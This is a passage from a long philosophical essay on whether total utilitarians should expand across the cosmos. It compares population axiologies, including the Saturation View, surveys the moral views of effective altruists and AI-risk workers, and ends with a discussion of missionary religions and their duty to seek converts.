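| 100 million years | 2% | 51% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 62.5% |
| 10 billion years | 80% | no chance is high enough |
| 150 billion years | all but 55 galaxies | no chance is high enough |

Waiting could also let people build faster ships. The volume a ship can reach grows with the cube of its speed, so raising the top speed from 10% to 11% of the speed of light increases the reachable volume by a third. The settlers should be willing to wait more than a billion years for that improvement alone.

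The amount of matter settlers can reach grows with the cube of their speed, so ships permanently held to a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a thousandth as much as ships that travel at nearly the speed of light. A rule that postpones departure by ten million years deprives the settlers of 0.2% of what they want, while a rule that slows every journey forever could deprive them of 99.9%. Both rules limit the rate of expansion, but over cosmic distances the second amounts to a cap on its extent.

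Stars burn fuel while the settlers wait, as Bostrom's opening image suggests, but this loss will hardly matter if future engineers can extract energy by dropping matter into black holes or by something similar. The black hole method can release 5.7% of the matter's mass, while Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of theirs as light. Delay could even help simulated minds once the settlers have secured the matter, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy in colder surroundings and the universe is cooling. If nothing else limited the hardware, the same energy might support a trillion times as much computation in 500 billion years as it does now. Ord treats this as an upper bound, and other researchers have questioned the strategy.

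Total utilitarians who accept these figures can therefore be very patient about when expansion happens, but they have strong reasons to care how far it eventually goes. On their view, a cap that left half the reachable galaxies empty would forfeit half the achievable value, whether it took effect tomorrow or a million years from now.

### Whether the future would be large and good

Bostrom assumes that the added lives would be worthwhile and calls this a weak assumption. People commonly think that most lives today are worth living, and any civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But it might not do so. Hanson's frontier colonists, for instance, would spend their resources on the next launch. The expected value of settlement is positive only if good futures, weighted by probability, outweigh bad ones. If the bad futures are as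 bad as the good ones are good, their probability must be below one half, and if they are ten times as bad, it must be below one in eleven. On views that give suffering extra weight, it must be lower still.

It is also an open question whether ships could travel between groups of galaxies. They would have to last for millions of years, stop at the far end and then build a new outpost. Very fast ships need enormous energy and hit interstellar dust much harder. Ord thinks such journeys would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. This makes Bostrom's biological estimate less cautious than it looks, because it avoids assumptions about digital minds but assumes that bodies, or the means to grow them, can survive the trip. If nobody can leave our own group of galaxies, settlers have even less reason to hurry, because gravity holds the group together against cosmic expansion, but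 they also have far less to gain.

In the most detailed challenge, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) grants a broadly totalist population axiology but argues that writers in this field have overestimated, by many orders of magnitude, the value of reducing existential risk.

He starts with a claim from a later paper by Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any given time for the next billion years, there will be about 10^16 future lives, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10^8 lives. This cut is larger than it sounds because it applies to the cumulative risk over ten million centuries. To have even a one in 10^8 chance of lasting that long, humanity must face a risk of less than two in a million per century. Many people who use such arguments put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. From that level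 of risk, achieving Bostrom's reduction would require making the world about a hundred thousand times safer in every century, including centuries over which people now living have little control.

Thorstad then adds the other risks that remain after someone has reduced one of them. Let v be the value of each century humanity survives and r the constant risk of extinction per century. The expected value of the future is

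v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a 20% risk this comes to only four centuries' worth of value. An estimate of 10^36 future lives in the Milky Way falls to 4 × 10^25 at that level of risk, and to about 10^27 at a risk of 1%. Removing all the risk from the present century, but none from later ones, would raise the sum to v/r, a gain of exactly v. The gain is one century's worth of value, however dangerous the world is, because the old risk returns in the next century.

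Settlement changes the formula because v grows as people spread. Thorstad examines a model by Tarsney in which people start expanding after a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light. There, spending on extinction risk beats spending on global health if the later risk stays below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad then supposes that each colony spends a thousand years growing before it sends out the next one, five light years away. With that change, the later risk must stay below about 0.15% per century. This suggests that the astronomical numbers depend heavily on colonies expanding with little delay.

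Fertility is falling in most of the world, and Thorstad reports a projection that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if rates settle at 1.66 births per woman. He suggests that digital populations, if programmed to value expansion, would be far more likely than humans to approach the limits of what the universe can hold. Total utilitarians might then have reason to favour such populations, perhaps even when humans would lose out. Thorstad leaves readers to decide what to make of this. The result is uncomfortable because it gives people who do not value expansion for its own sake a reason to create beings who do.

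Defenders of astronomical stakes can reply with the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If this is true, surviving this century could secure nearly all of the future's value. Thorstad doubts the hypothesis, and he shows that people who believe the present is very dangerous need it most.

The settlers' patience requires the same hypothesis. Waiting 50 million years would lose 1% of the reachable galaxies, but the risk of extinction during the wait would stay below 1% only if the risk per century were below one in 50 million. Suppose instead that people who remain on Earth face a risk of 0.1% per century and that settling space would remove it. The expected loss from a century's delay would then be 50,000 times greater from extinction than from receding galaxies, and the settlers would be right to hurry.

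### Whether settling space makes people safer

Advocates of space settlement often assume that it would reduce the risk of human extinction, because no single disaster could reach every colony. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued the opposite in *Dark Skies* (2020). In his account, the most important product of space technology so far is the long-range missile, which made nuclear war faster and harder to stop. People who could deflect asteroids away from Earth could also steer one toward it. Colonies elsewhere in the solar system would have their own interests, might eventually diverge biologically from people on Earth, and could drop heavy objects on Earth, which could not easily strike back. Deudney also expected expansion to strengthen oppressive governments and weaken restraints on dangerous technologies. He wanted people to forgo colonies and use space for purposes such as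 arms control and environmental monitoring.

The standard reply is that a civilisation spread over many distant worlds can survive the loss of any one of them. Ord, whose paper is about physical limits rather than about Deudney, compares such a civilisation to a species, which can outlive any one of its members. This is persuasive for local accidents such as an asteroid impact, but weaker for weapons, because an enemy can send them wherever colonists can go. Ord also notes that as long as distant settlements can reach one another, war or ideology could spread between them and cause disaster across a large region. A catastrophe in one group of galaxies could affect others for about 150 billion years, until the expansion of the universe has isolated each group.

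In 2019, the astronomer Milan Ćirković defended space settlement as humanity's only long-term option, in reply to an argument by Émile Torres that resembles Deudney's. Earth will become less habitable in about a billion years, so humanity must eventually leave if it is to have a longer future. But it could still wait a very long time before doing so.

The dangers Deudney describes come mainly from rivalry within one solar system over the coming centuries, and a total utilitarian has little reason to insist on taking these risks now. A million-year ban on colonies would put 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies settled, the ban would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of eventual success by more than 0.02 percentage points. The disagreement becomes serious only if the ban is permanent, or if the power needed to enforce it would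 be hard to remove later. Neither side can estimate these risks well, because nobody has founded a colony on another world and the history of missiles is only one case.

### How many people who work on AI risk are total utilitarians

Bostrom's argument has been influential among people who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and critics sometimes treat it as the reason these people are worried. Most of the survey evidence comes from the effective altruism movement, which tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources and has many members working on AI risk.

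In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 80.7% of respondents identified with consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine which acts are right, and especially with its utilitarian form. They chose from four preset answers, which the survey did not define. The 2,513 valid responses came mostly from people reached through media connected with the effective altruism movement, so they are not a random sample. In *What do staff at CEA believe?*, a rough internal poll at the Centre for Effective Altruism, about a third of respondents called themselves "very consequentialist". Many others leaned that way when choosing projects but took a more ordinary approach to daily life.

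*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and a comparison group of 176 demographically similar adults. The study used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which separately measures support for helping everyone impartially and willingness to harm a few people to benefit many. The effective altruists scored highest on impartial help and were also more accepting of harm for the greater good. The organ donors also scored above the comparison group on impartial help, so strong concern for strangers does not require a utilitarian outlook.

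None of these figures measures how many people are total utilitarians. A consequentialist may care only about people who will exist anyway, and someone can help strangers impartially without thinking that adding more people would make the world better. Questions about the future are closer to the premises of Bostrom's argument, and effective altruists are divided on them. In the 2022 round of the *EA Survey*, 46% agreed and 37% disagreed that effects on the very long-term future are "the most important consideration when it comes to doing good". Only 27% agreed that most of the future's expected value lies in digital or other nonbiological minds, while 43% disagreed. Respondents also split on being roughly neutral about risk, even at higher odds of having no impact, with 37% in favor and 41% against.

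Responses changed little in the 2024 round, which had about 1,850 respondents. Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, report that the average answer on the long-term future was neutral, with respondents clustered on each side. Yet about 70% rated AI risk a top or near-top priority. If agreement about the long-term future was still no higher than 46%, roughly a quarter of respondents must have given AI risk high priority without agreeing that the long-term future matters most.

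The two beliefs are correlated. Respondents who rated AI risk more highly assigned almost twice as large a share of resources to causes labelled "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". The label makes this hard to interpret, because a respondent who expects an AI catastrophe within ten years could choose that category without caring about distant galaxies. But respondents who agreed with the separate statement about the long-term future also tended to be more concerned about AI.

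There is less evidence about people outside the movement, or about AI researchers in particular. In the *2022 Survey Results* from LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, 111 of about 180 respondents accepted or leaned toward consequentialism. AE Studio, a technology company, surveyed about 375 effective altruists and AI safety researchers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the effective altruists were poor at predicting which causes their community considered promising. If members misjudge one another's priorities, outsiders should be careful about inferring those priorities from famous papers.

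A person can also worry about AI without accepting Bostrom's premises about future lives. He calculated in 2003 that sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. Reducing the chance of such a disaster by one percentage point would save an expected 2.4 billion years of life among people already alive. For someone who counts only those people and expects none of them to benefit from settling space, Bostrom thought extinction would be a very important concern but would have to compete with poverty, hunger and disease.

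## Aggregative views that limit or oppose growth

The settlers want every star because they count each additional happy life in full. Philosophers have developed several views that judge outcomes by individual well-being but don't count lives this way. Depending on the view, someone might welcome a small colony but care little about enlarging it, regret a colony of fairly contented people, or see no loss in an empty planet.

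### Ten people and a possible colony

Suppose ten people exist, each with a lifetime well-being of 8, on a scale where lives below 0 are not worth living. They can found a colony of ten more people without lowering their own well-being. Each colonist would have a well-being of 5 on poor land or 12 on rich land. Greaves's *Population axiology* surveys the main formulas, and the table applies them to this choice. Here n is the number of people and a is their average well-being.

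| View | Value of a population | No colony | Colony on poor land | Colony on rich land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | n × a | 80 | 130 | 200 |
| Average | a | 8 | 6.5 | 10 |
| Critical-level, with level 2 | n × (a − 2) | 60 | 90 | 160 |
| Critical-level, with level 6 | n × (a − 6) | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Variable-value | a × 100n/(n + 100) | 72.7 | 108.3 | 166.7 |

A colony on rich land counts as a gain in every row. On poor land, it counts as a loss under the average view and the higher critical level, although every colonist would be glad to be alive and nobody else would be worse off.

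The average view gives no weight to the number of people as such. If ten people have an average welfare of 8, adding ten more at exactly 8 makes the outcome neither better nor worse. But the view can still favour using more resources. If the original ten could keep getting happier by using more stars, it would favour giving them every star.

A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above that level. If the level is 6, each colonist on poor land with a welfare of 5 counts as a loss of 1. But the view is still linear in the number of people, like the settlers' own, so a colonist with a welfare of 12 adds 6 whether she is the eleventh person or the ten-billionth. Settlers who held this view might give each family more room, but they would still want to settle every system that could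 support lives above the critical level.

Variable-value views come closest to setting a stopping point for growth. *Value and population size* (Hurka 1983) sets out principles to capture the common thought that extra people matter more when there are few people than when there are many. The function in the table is one simple way to do this. It implies that a new person improves the world only if her well-being exceeds a × n/(n + 100). With ten people at 8, that threshold is 0.73, so adding the colony on poor land is an improvement. With ten thousand people at 8, the threshold is 7.92, and doubling the population by adding people at 5 would reduce the value from 792 to 647. However many people live at 8, the total value can't exceed 800, so a group of ten thousand already has 99% of the value it could reach at that standard of living.

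The constant of 100 is arbitrary, however, and moral judgements may require a much larger one. If someone expects 10^17 people to live in the future and thinks that adding a life half as good as the average would still be an improvement, she has to replace the 100 with at least 10^17. The value of extra people then hardly diminishes until the population approaches that size.

The main reason for rejecting the total view is what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten people at 8 have a total of 80, while 8,001 people at 0.01, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 80.01, so the total view ranks the larger population higher. The average view doesn't, and neither does the variable-value view in the table, on which no number of people at 0.01 can be worth more than 1. The critical-level view with level 6 avoids the original conclusion but implies a milder version, since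 it ranks 2,001 people at 6.01 above ten at 8.

Views that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion have other counterintuitive implications. If one person at −5 joined the original ten, the average would fall to 6.8, whereas the colony on poor land would reduce it to 6.5. The average view therefore implies that, in this case, adding one life of misery is better than adding ten good ones. Critical-level and variable-value views have the same implication with other numbers. Greaves reports a series of theorems, each proving that no ranking can satisfy every principle in a certain set of attractive principles. Every set includes the denial of the Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it. Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, formulated a variable-value theory but accepted the conclusion instead, and recommended the total view for impartial comparisons about the future.

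### Neutrality about making happy people

Critics of utilitarianism used to object that it would oblige people to have as many children as possible, provided the children would be happy on balance. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, traced this objection to a fallacy. On his reading, the classical utilitarians thought that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. It does not follow that there should be more people. He argued that a utilitarian duty requires somebody whose happiness would change, and a child who is never conceived isn't somebody who has missed out.

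Narveson imagined a king who tells the people of Fervia that their happiness is about to rise, because a city of extremely happy Martians will join the country. The average does go up, but no existing Fervian is any happier. By the same reasoning, the ten people have no moral reason to found a colony on rich land, even though it would raise the average from 8 to 10. Narveson thought that, apart from effects on others, the size of the population is "purely a matter of taste". Similarly, people ought to keep their promises, but they don't have to make as many as they can.

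Narveson did recognise a duty not to have a child who would be miserable. A couple who knowingly have such a child break a rule about how to treat children, while a couple who have no children do not. Much later, he described his main point as the claim that utilitarianism requires only making people happy, not making happy people.

Many people find it appealing to think that adding a person is neither better nor worse than not adding her, but this view is hard to turn into a ranking of outcomes. If adding a colonist at welfare level 5 is exactly as good as not adding her, and adding her at level 12 is also exactly as good as not adding her, then her life at 5 and her life at 12 must be equally good outcomes, which is absurd. Greaves credits this argument to the philosopher John Broome.

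One way to repair the view that adding people is neutral is to count only people who will exist whatever anyone decides. If the options are to leave a planet empty, to settle it with a woman whose well-being would be 5, or to settle it with the same woman at 12, she is missing from one option, so the view ignores her well-being and treats all three alike. If the empty planet is ruled out, her well-being counts. Another repair makes populations of different sizes incomparable, but then nobody can say that it would be worse to add one person whose arrival turned everyone else's bliss into torment. People who are neutral about adding people can easily say that leaving space unsettled is no loss, but they find it much harder to explain why, if people do settle it, they should settle it well.

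Neutrality about creating new people also limits expansion less than it seems to. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that some people now alive might survive long enough to benefit from space settlement and then have enormously long and good lives. Someone who cares only about existing people could therefore want settlement to be fast as well as safe, because people die while they wait. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach and about 8 billion people are alive, so an equal division would give each person two and a half galaxies. If a person's well-being levels off once they have the resources of one star system, less than a tenth of the Milky Way would be enough for everybody. But if each further year of life is worth as much as the last, and more energy makes more years possible, today's population could benefit from using all the reachable galaxies.

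### Views that give priority to suffering

Suppose a colony would contain nine people with a well-being of 8 and one with a well-being of −10. On the total view, the colony is a gain of 62. If each unit of suffering weighs as much as ten units of happiness, it is a loss of 28, and a million such colonies are a loss of 28 million. This weighted view also adds up well-being across everyone, but it implies that more such settlement is worse in direct proportion to its size.

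The essayist Brian Tomasik, who gives priority to reducing suffering, has argued that settling space would probably multiply it. Settlers might take wild animals to other planets, or run vast numbers of simulations containing beings who suffer. The strength of this case depends on how future people would behave and how much weight suffering deserves. Tomasik is more pessimistic about future behavior than most writers are, and he gives suffering more weight.

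The same values can favour expansion if suffering already exists on other planets. Most small wild animals die young, and Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, find it plausible that their average well-being is negative, at least if well-being consists of pleasure and pain. If other planets have wildlife like Earth's, a group devoted to relieving suffering would have a reason to reach every one of them. It might also want to claim empty star systems before a more callous civilisation did.

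The limits at issue in the settlers' dispute would be poorly suited to these rescuers. The settlers would lose nothing under a non-encroachment rule, but it would stop the rescuers from intervening in inhabited places, which is their whole purpose. Anyone who expects colonies to spread misery would welcome a permanent cap, which the settlers would strongly oppose.

### The Saturation View

A total utilitarian who could create digital minds would have reason to find the design that produces the most well-being per unit of energy and copy it until no matter was left. MacAskill calls this the Monoculture Problem in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (draft, April 2026) and proposes a population axiology, developed with Christian Tarsney, that avoids it.

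The problem affects many views besides the total view. If ten very different people have well-being ranging from 8 to 10, raising all of them to 10 would surely be an improvement. If only levels of well-being matter, the result is as good as ten identical copies of the happiest person, so the ten copies are better than the original ten people. MacAskill thinks this conclusion is wrong and that variety is good in itself. He points out that most people, offered an extremely long life, would not choose to spend it repeating their single best moment, even if they could never get bored. Similarly, a great sculpture seems to add more to the world than its thousandth replica.

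The view assigns every experience a type, which records what the experience is like but not how good it is. Awe and cosiness are different types, for example. Types form a landscape on which similar ones lie close together. Each experience adds intensity to its own spot and the area around it, in proportion to its well-being. A function φ converts the intensity at each spot into illumination, rising steeply at first and then flattening toward a ceiling, so near-copies of an experience add less and less. The value of a world is

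V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds,

where I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the intensities of good and bad experience at spot s, and C(s) is the most value that spot can hold. The sum of C over the whole landscape is finite, so V has an upper limit.

The draft illustrates this with a landscape of cells in a three-by-three grid. An experience in an outer cell spreads its well-being equally over that cell and all the cells touching it, including diagonally. Barely good experiences belong to the central cell and contribute well-being only there. The function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1), and each cell can hold at most one unit of value.

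Suppose each life counts as one experience in this grid. If the ten people at 8 are identical and belong to the middle cell of the top row, their 80 units of well-being spread over the six cells in the top two rows. Each cell receives 13.3 units and reaches an illumination of 0.93, for a total value of 5.58. Adding ten more copies would raise this to only 5.78, while adding ten people at 8 from the middle cell of the bottom row instead would raise it to 8.47. The total stays below 6 however many copies are added from the top row, but a varied population can bring it arbitrarily close to 9. Barely good lives can never be worth more than 1 in total, so the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow.

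### How much of the cosmos would be enough

With only nine cells, a few dozen people come close to the maximum, but the full theory needs a far larger landscape. Forethought's draft suggests that approaching the best possible future would take at least trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. It also keeps φ nearly linear until near-copies become very numerous, because in everyday cases a second happy person seems to matter about as much as the first. The draft considers the possibility that a region needs trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to become half bright.

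Whether this view restrains anyone depends on the product of these two numbers. The table assumes 10^24 separate regions with people spread evenly among them and, for simplicity, counts lives instead of experiences. It uses Bostrom's estimate for digital minds, which implies that one star could support about 10^32 lives over a billion years.

| Near-copies that make a region half bright | Lives needed for half of all possible value | Stars needed |
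|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 10^27 | a hundred-thousandth of one star |
| A trillion | 10^36 | 10,000 |
| A trillion trillion trillion | 10^60 | 10^28, a million times more than are within reach |

People who accept the first row could achieve most of what they want without leaving the solar system. On the last row, value stays almost exactly proportional to resources across every star humanity could ever reach. The settlers could then adopt the Saturation View without changing their plans, except that they would create different lives instead of copies. The draft doesn't specify which numbers to use, but the view's near-linearity, which makes it sensible in daily life, also favors the last row.

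The shape of φ matters too. The draft mentions a function that stays linear to within one part in 10,000 until a region is half bright. People who used it would pursue resources as keenly as the settlers up to that point, then lose interest much more suddenly.

Even in the last row, the view changes how its holders see their neighbours. In a reply to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill observes that a future of joyful and diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all of them resembled human lives. He also suggests that variety could be a moral public good. If everyone independently pursued the best life for themselves, they might all end up living the same way, so groups that value variety could agree to live differently. Settlers who held this view might want some galaxies to go to people unlike themselves, which a total utilitarian usually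 would not.

### Objections to the Saturation View

One reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why illumination should have a ceiling instead of following a logarithm. Under a logarithm, near-copies would still add less and less, but enough barely happy lives could again outweigh a utopia. Part of the draft's reply is that there is only so much terrain to illuminate. This explains why the landscape is finite, but not why each spot has a maximum brightness. The better reply appeals directly to the judgement that some rich and varied world is better than any number of copies of one good life. If that judgement is correct, illumination cannot grow without limit as copies are added.

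The ceiling also lets people refuse a series of gambles, each with a 99.9% chance of multiplying all well-being by ten and a 0.1% chance of losing everything. Someone who accepted 50,000 of these gambles would have about two chances in 10^22 of avoiding ruin. A person who valued N happy lives at ln(1 + N) would also stop, at around 10^999 lives, but she would gamble again at any odds if the prize were large enough. Someone whose valuation had a ceiling would refuse bad enough odds whatever the prize. People who don't share the judgement about copies have little reason to accept this view, and MacAskill agrees that it probably won't persuade them.

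The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that replacing copies of the best life with a varied population makes particular people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill answers that a strict rule against such changes would also exclude any value in art or nature beyond what they do for people. He adds that someone who chooses a varied life over endless repetition of her best moment also makes some of her moments worse than they could have been, but has a better life as a result. This comparison supports his view only if separate people are relevantly like moments in one life, which Nozick would deny.

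If the view counted whole lives, it could prioritise helping people with very unusual lives over helping worse-off people with ordinary ones. The draft favours counting experiences for this reason. But then enough lives in which ecstasy and agony almost cancel out could be better than a population of excellent lives, because together they could contain every kind of wonderful experience. MacAskill doesn't find that conclusion repugnant.

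Another reader objected that the value of helping people here would depend on what happens in distant galaxies. The draft answers that ancient Egyptians or aliens matter to our choices only if their experiences closely resemble those we could create, and only if there are enormously many of them. If perfect copies of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would seem natural to prefer creating something new. This is reassuring about ordinary choices but less so about settling space, because the settlers could spend a billion years creating kinds of experience that unseen aliens had created long before, and never find out.

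MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against the view is what it implies about very bad worlds. If suffering saturates as happiness does, then once there is enough of it, more suffering of a similar kind hardly matters. It could even be better to add a vast amount of such suffering along with one barely happy life than to do nothing. He replies that any view that limits how bad things can get has similar results when combined with expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering, and an act would create one barely happy life if it is empty and a trillion miserable lives if it is full. If the existing suffering is close enough to the lower limit, the act has positive expected value on such a view. Setting the limit astronomically low would make these cases rare but not eliminate them.

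Some readers doubted that varied tortures are worse than the same torture repeated. MacAskill's intuitions are mixed, and he notes that the view could treat all bad experiences as one type.

Alternatively, an aggregative view can let suffering add up without limit while the value of happiness levels off. A tiny risk of enough suffering could then outweigh a near-certain utopia. This view also limits expansion, because each new star system eventually adds almost no value from happiness but still brings some suffering. If the value of happiness across R systems is 1 − e^(−R/10), and each system brings suffering worth a millionth of the maximum, the best number of systems is about 115, the same number at which the monks guarding their valley stopped.

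### Large background populations

The average view opposed the colony on poor land, but that calculation left out everyone else who has ever lived. Suppose Z other people exist whatever the ten decide, with an average well-being of c. The average for everyone is then

c + n(a − c)/(n + Z).

The numerator is the critical-level formula, with c as the critical level. If a million others have an average of 2, the overall average is 2 + 60/1,000,010 without the colony and 2 + 90/1,000,020 with it. Because the denominators are almost the same, the average view now ranks the options as a critical-level view with level 2 does, and the colony on poor land is now an improvement on the average view.

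Tarsney and Thomas prove that, with a large enough background population, average and variable-value views rank options as a critical-level view does, and several egalitarian views come to agree with additive views that give extra weight to the worse off. But a view that discounts people geometrically by rank, starting from the worst off, leads to what they call the Snobbish Conclusion. On this view, adding a single excellent life, just short of the best in the background, can make things so much worse that no number of even better lives could compensate.

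The real background population is large. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10^11 wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that at least a tenth of them died each year. That gives at least 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20.

"Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds" illustrates the effect of background population on the value of human survival with an example in which 10^10 people are alive now and 10^17 more will live if humanity avoids catastrophe. Average well-being is 1 for the present generation, 2 for future people and 0 for the background population, and the chance of catastrophe is one half. With no background population, a small reduction in risk is worth, on the average view, about 2 units of the present generation's average well-being per unit of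 probability. This rises to about 4,000 with a background population of 10^13 and about 20 million with one of 10^20, which is almost exactly what the corresponding critical-level view implies. At 20 million, reducing the risk by one in 100 million would justify giving up a fifth of everyone's present well-being.

For an average utilitarian, the size of the background population therefore determines how much expansion is worthwhile. In the formula above, a new population as large as the background produces half the greatest possible change in the average. If the background consists of 10^20 animals on Earth, settling about a thousand stars would match it, using Bostrom's estimate for biological humans and a billion years of settlement. But the whole universe appears to be at least a hundred times larger than the part we can reach. If civilisations elsewhere fill their own regions, the background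 could exceed any population humanity could create, and the value of expansion would remain nearly proportional to the number of people added, however far humanity expanded.

The background population also determines whether expansion is good at all, and nobody knows whether it is closer to mostly small animals with average welfare near zero or mostly flourishing aliens at 9. In the first case, nearly any happy colony raises the average, while in the second, even the original ten people at 8 lower it.

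Average utilitarians could avoid this dependence by counting only the people their choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that this can create conflict between agents with the same values. In their example, an earlier agent creates either one person at welfare 0, who will live and die before a later agent's choice takes effect, or one person at −1, who will live after it. The later agent then creates either three people at 5 or one at 6. If the person at 0 was created, that person no longer counts, so the later agent chooses the one at 6 for the higher average. If the person at −1 was created, three people at 5 produce a better average than one at 6. The earlier agent, who prefers three people at 5, therefore creates a life not worth living so that the later agent will choose them. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three at 5.

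The theorems cover views that depend only on how many people have each level of well-being, so they don't apply directly to the Saturation View, but something similar happens there. In a region that is already bright, φ is almost flat and almost straight, so each further experience adds very little value, and the total added is almost proportional to the number of experiences. Against a large and varied background, people who hold the view would have a linear reason to expand, weighted heavily toward experiences that are still rare.

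### Infinite worlds

The universe may be infinite and contain infinitely many happy people. If so, total welfare is already infinite, and filling another galaxy with happy lives doesn't increase it. If there is also infinite suffering, the total is undefined. In either case, the total view, taken literally, gives no reason to settle another planet or relieve a famine.

Tarsney and Thomas suggest a natural repair, which is to compare only the finite parts in which two outcomes differ. Under the total view, this gives the settlers the same reason to expand as before. Repairs that also cover infinite differences are harder to find. Some add up well-being within an ever-growing region of space, but then moving happy planets slightly closer together could justify adding any finite number of miserable ones. Ord has proposed using numbers that distinguish between infinities of different sizes, but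 notes in the draft that this leaves many comparisons undecided unless someone makes an arbitrary mathematical choice.

On the Saturation View, every world has a finite value, and adding a few new kinds of life to a world with infinitely many copies of one life makes it better. But if the universe already contains infinitely many examples of every kind of experience, nothing anyone does can add to its value, as several readers objected. The draft grants that our universe may be like this, and suggests counting further examples as infinitesimal improvements, which only break ties between worlds of equal value. The settlers could then still rank a full galaxy above an empty one, but only by an infinitesimal amount.

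## Missionary religions and the demand for converts

The settlers can fill a galaxy with happy people without anyone's agreement, but for some religions, winning agreement matters more than almost anything else. In December 1873 the philologist Friedrich Max Müller gave his *Lecture on Missions* in Westminster Abbey. He classed Buddhism, Christianity and Islam as missionary from their beginning, and Judaism, Zoroastrianism and Brahmanism (roughly, orthodox Hinduism) as opposed to all missionary enterprise. Müller thought this difference was fundamental, and he told his audience that the missionary religions were alive and the others were "dying or dead".

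Critics replied within months. Alfred Lyall, a British official in India, argued that Brahmanism gained more people each year than all the other religions in India combined, as hill and jungle peoples gradually assimilated into it. London's Chief Rabbi preached that the Jews had been the most proselytising people in the world, though they never had missionaries. Müller responded in 1874 with a definition he had left out. He wrote that a missionary religion is one whose founder or immediate successors made it a sacred duty to spread the truth and convert unbelievers. He pointed out that the English nobility also grows, but nobody would say that it proselytises.

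This answers Lyall but weakens the original lecture. If a religion is missionary because of a duty in its scriptures, a religion without that duty may still grow, and Müller had little reason to expect it to die. Scripture also doesn't determine whether believers will seek converts. Müller reported that some London Jews were planning a missionary society. Most Parsis, the Zoroastrians of India, conceded that Zoroaster had opposed seeking converts among the heathen, but thought that their dwindling numbers made converts necessary. They wanted converts for much the same reason that the monks wanted land around their valley. The division between missionary and non-missionary religions still caught on, and Thomas Arnold opened *The Preaching of Islam* (1896) by calling it "a literary commonplace".

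### How a religion comes to need converts

A religion needs converts if its followers believe that its teaching is true for everyone, that accepting it brings people a great good they would otherwise lack, and that believers have a duty to offer it. Without the last belief, a community can consider its teaching true and important for everyone without trying to spread it. According to Müller, the Parsis expected truth and light to win in the end but did very little to convert outsiders, and Brahmans punished people who came close enough to hear their prayers.

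Christians usually trace the duty to seek converts to the end of Matthew's Gospel, where Jesus tells his followers to "make disciples of all nations". *Ad Gentes*, a decree the world's Catholic bishops issued at the Second Vatican Council in 1965, quotes this command and calls the Church "missionary by her very nature". It says everyone must be converted and baptised. It adds that God can bring faith to people who have never heard the gospel through no fault of their own, but that people who know God made the Church necessary and still refuse to enter it cannot be saved.

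These two statements make it unclear whether preaching helps the hearer. Suppose a woman who never hears the gospel has a chance q of being saved, and would accept it with probability p if she heard it. If everyone who accepts is saved and everyone who hears and refuses is lost, preaching improves her prospects only if p is greater than q. Missionaries should then stay away from peoples who are unlikely to accept the gospel. The bishops have two replies. Many people who hear a sermon and walk away never come to believe that the Church is necessary, so the decree doesn't condemn them. The duty to preach also rests on Christ's command and on the glory of God, and both would remain even if a particular sermon helped nobody.

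In Islam, the duty is called *da'wa*, an invitation or call. The Quran instructs believers to invite people to God's way "with wisdom and kind advice" (16:125) and asks for a group among them who will call others to goodness (3:104). Commentators have disagreed about who must do this. *Tafsir al-Jalalayn*, a classical commentary, treats the call as a collective obligation, which some members can fulfil for the rest, because an ignorant person isn't capable of it. It also records another reading. The fourteenth-century scholar Ibn Kathir, in *The Command to Establish the Invitation to Allah*, assigns the duty to a segment of the community but also holds every member responsible according to ability.

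A modern commentary, *Tazkirul Quran*, describes a preacher who fears that God will call him to account if he keeps silent. On this view, his duty is to call people to the faith, and he can fulfil it without converting anyone. Müller thought that the Quran as a whole compels more than it invites, but he also quoted a verse that gives believers "no other task but to deliver the message" when their hearers turn away.

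The early Buddhist texts that Müller collected rely less on a command from above. In one story, the Buddha sends sixty fully awakened disciples out in all directions. In the monastic code's version, he does so for the welfare and happiness of many people and out of compassion for the world. In another text, the demon Māra urges the Buddha to die at once, but he refuses until his teaching is widely spread and known to many peoples. When Māra says that this has already happened, the Buddha agrees to die in three months. His condition was that people everywhere should be able to learn the teaching, and he could consider it met while most of the world remained unconverted. Belief in rebirth also makes conversion less urgent, because someone who ignores the teaching in this life may meet it again in another.

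A mission can therefore aim to offer people the faith, to make its teaching widely available, or to convert everyone. Only the aim of converting everyone gives believers a reason to count each remaining outsider as a failure.

### A law for everyone that asks nobody to join

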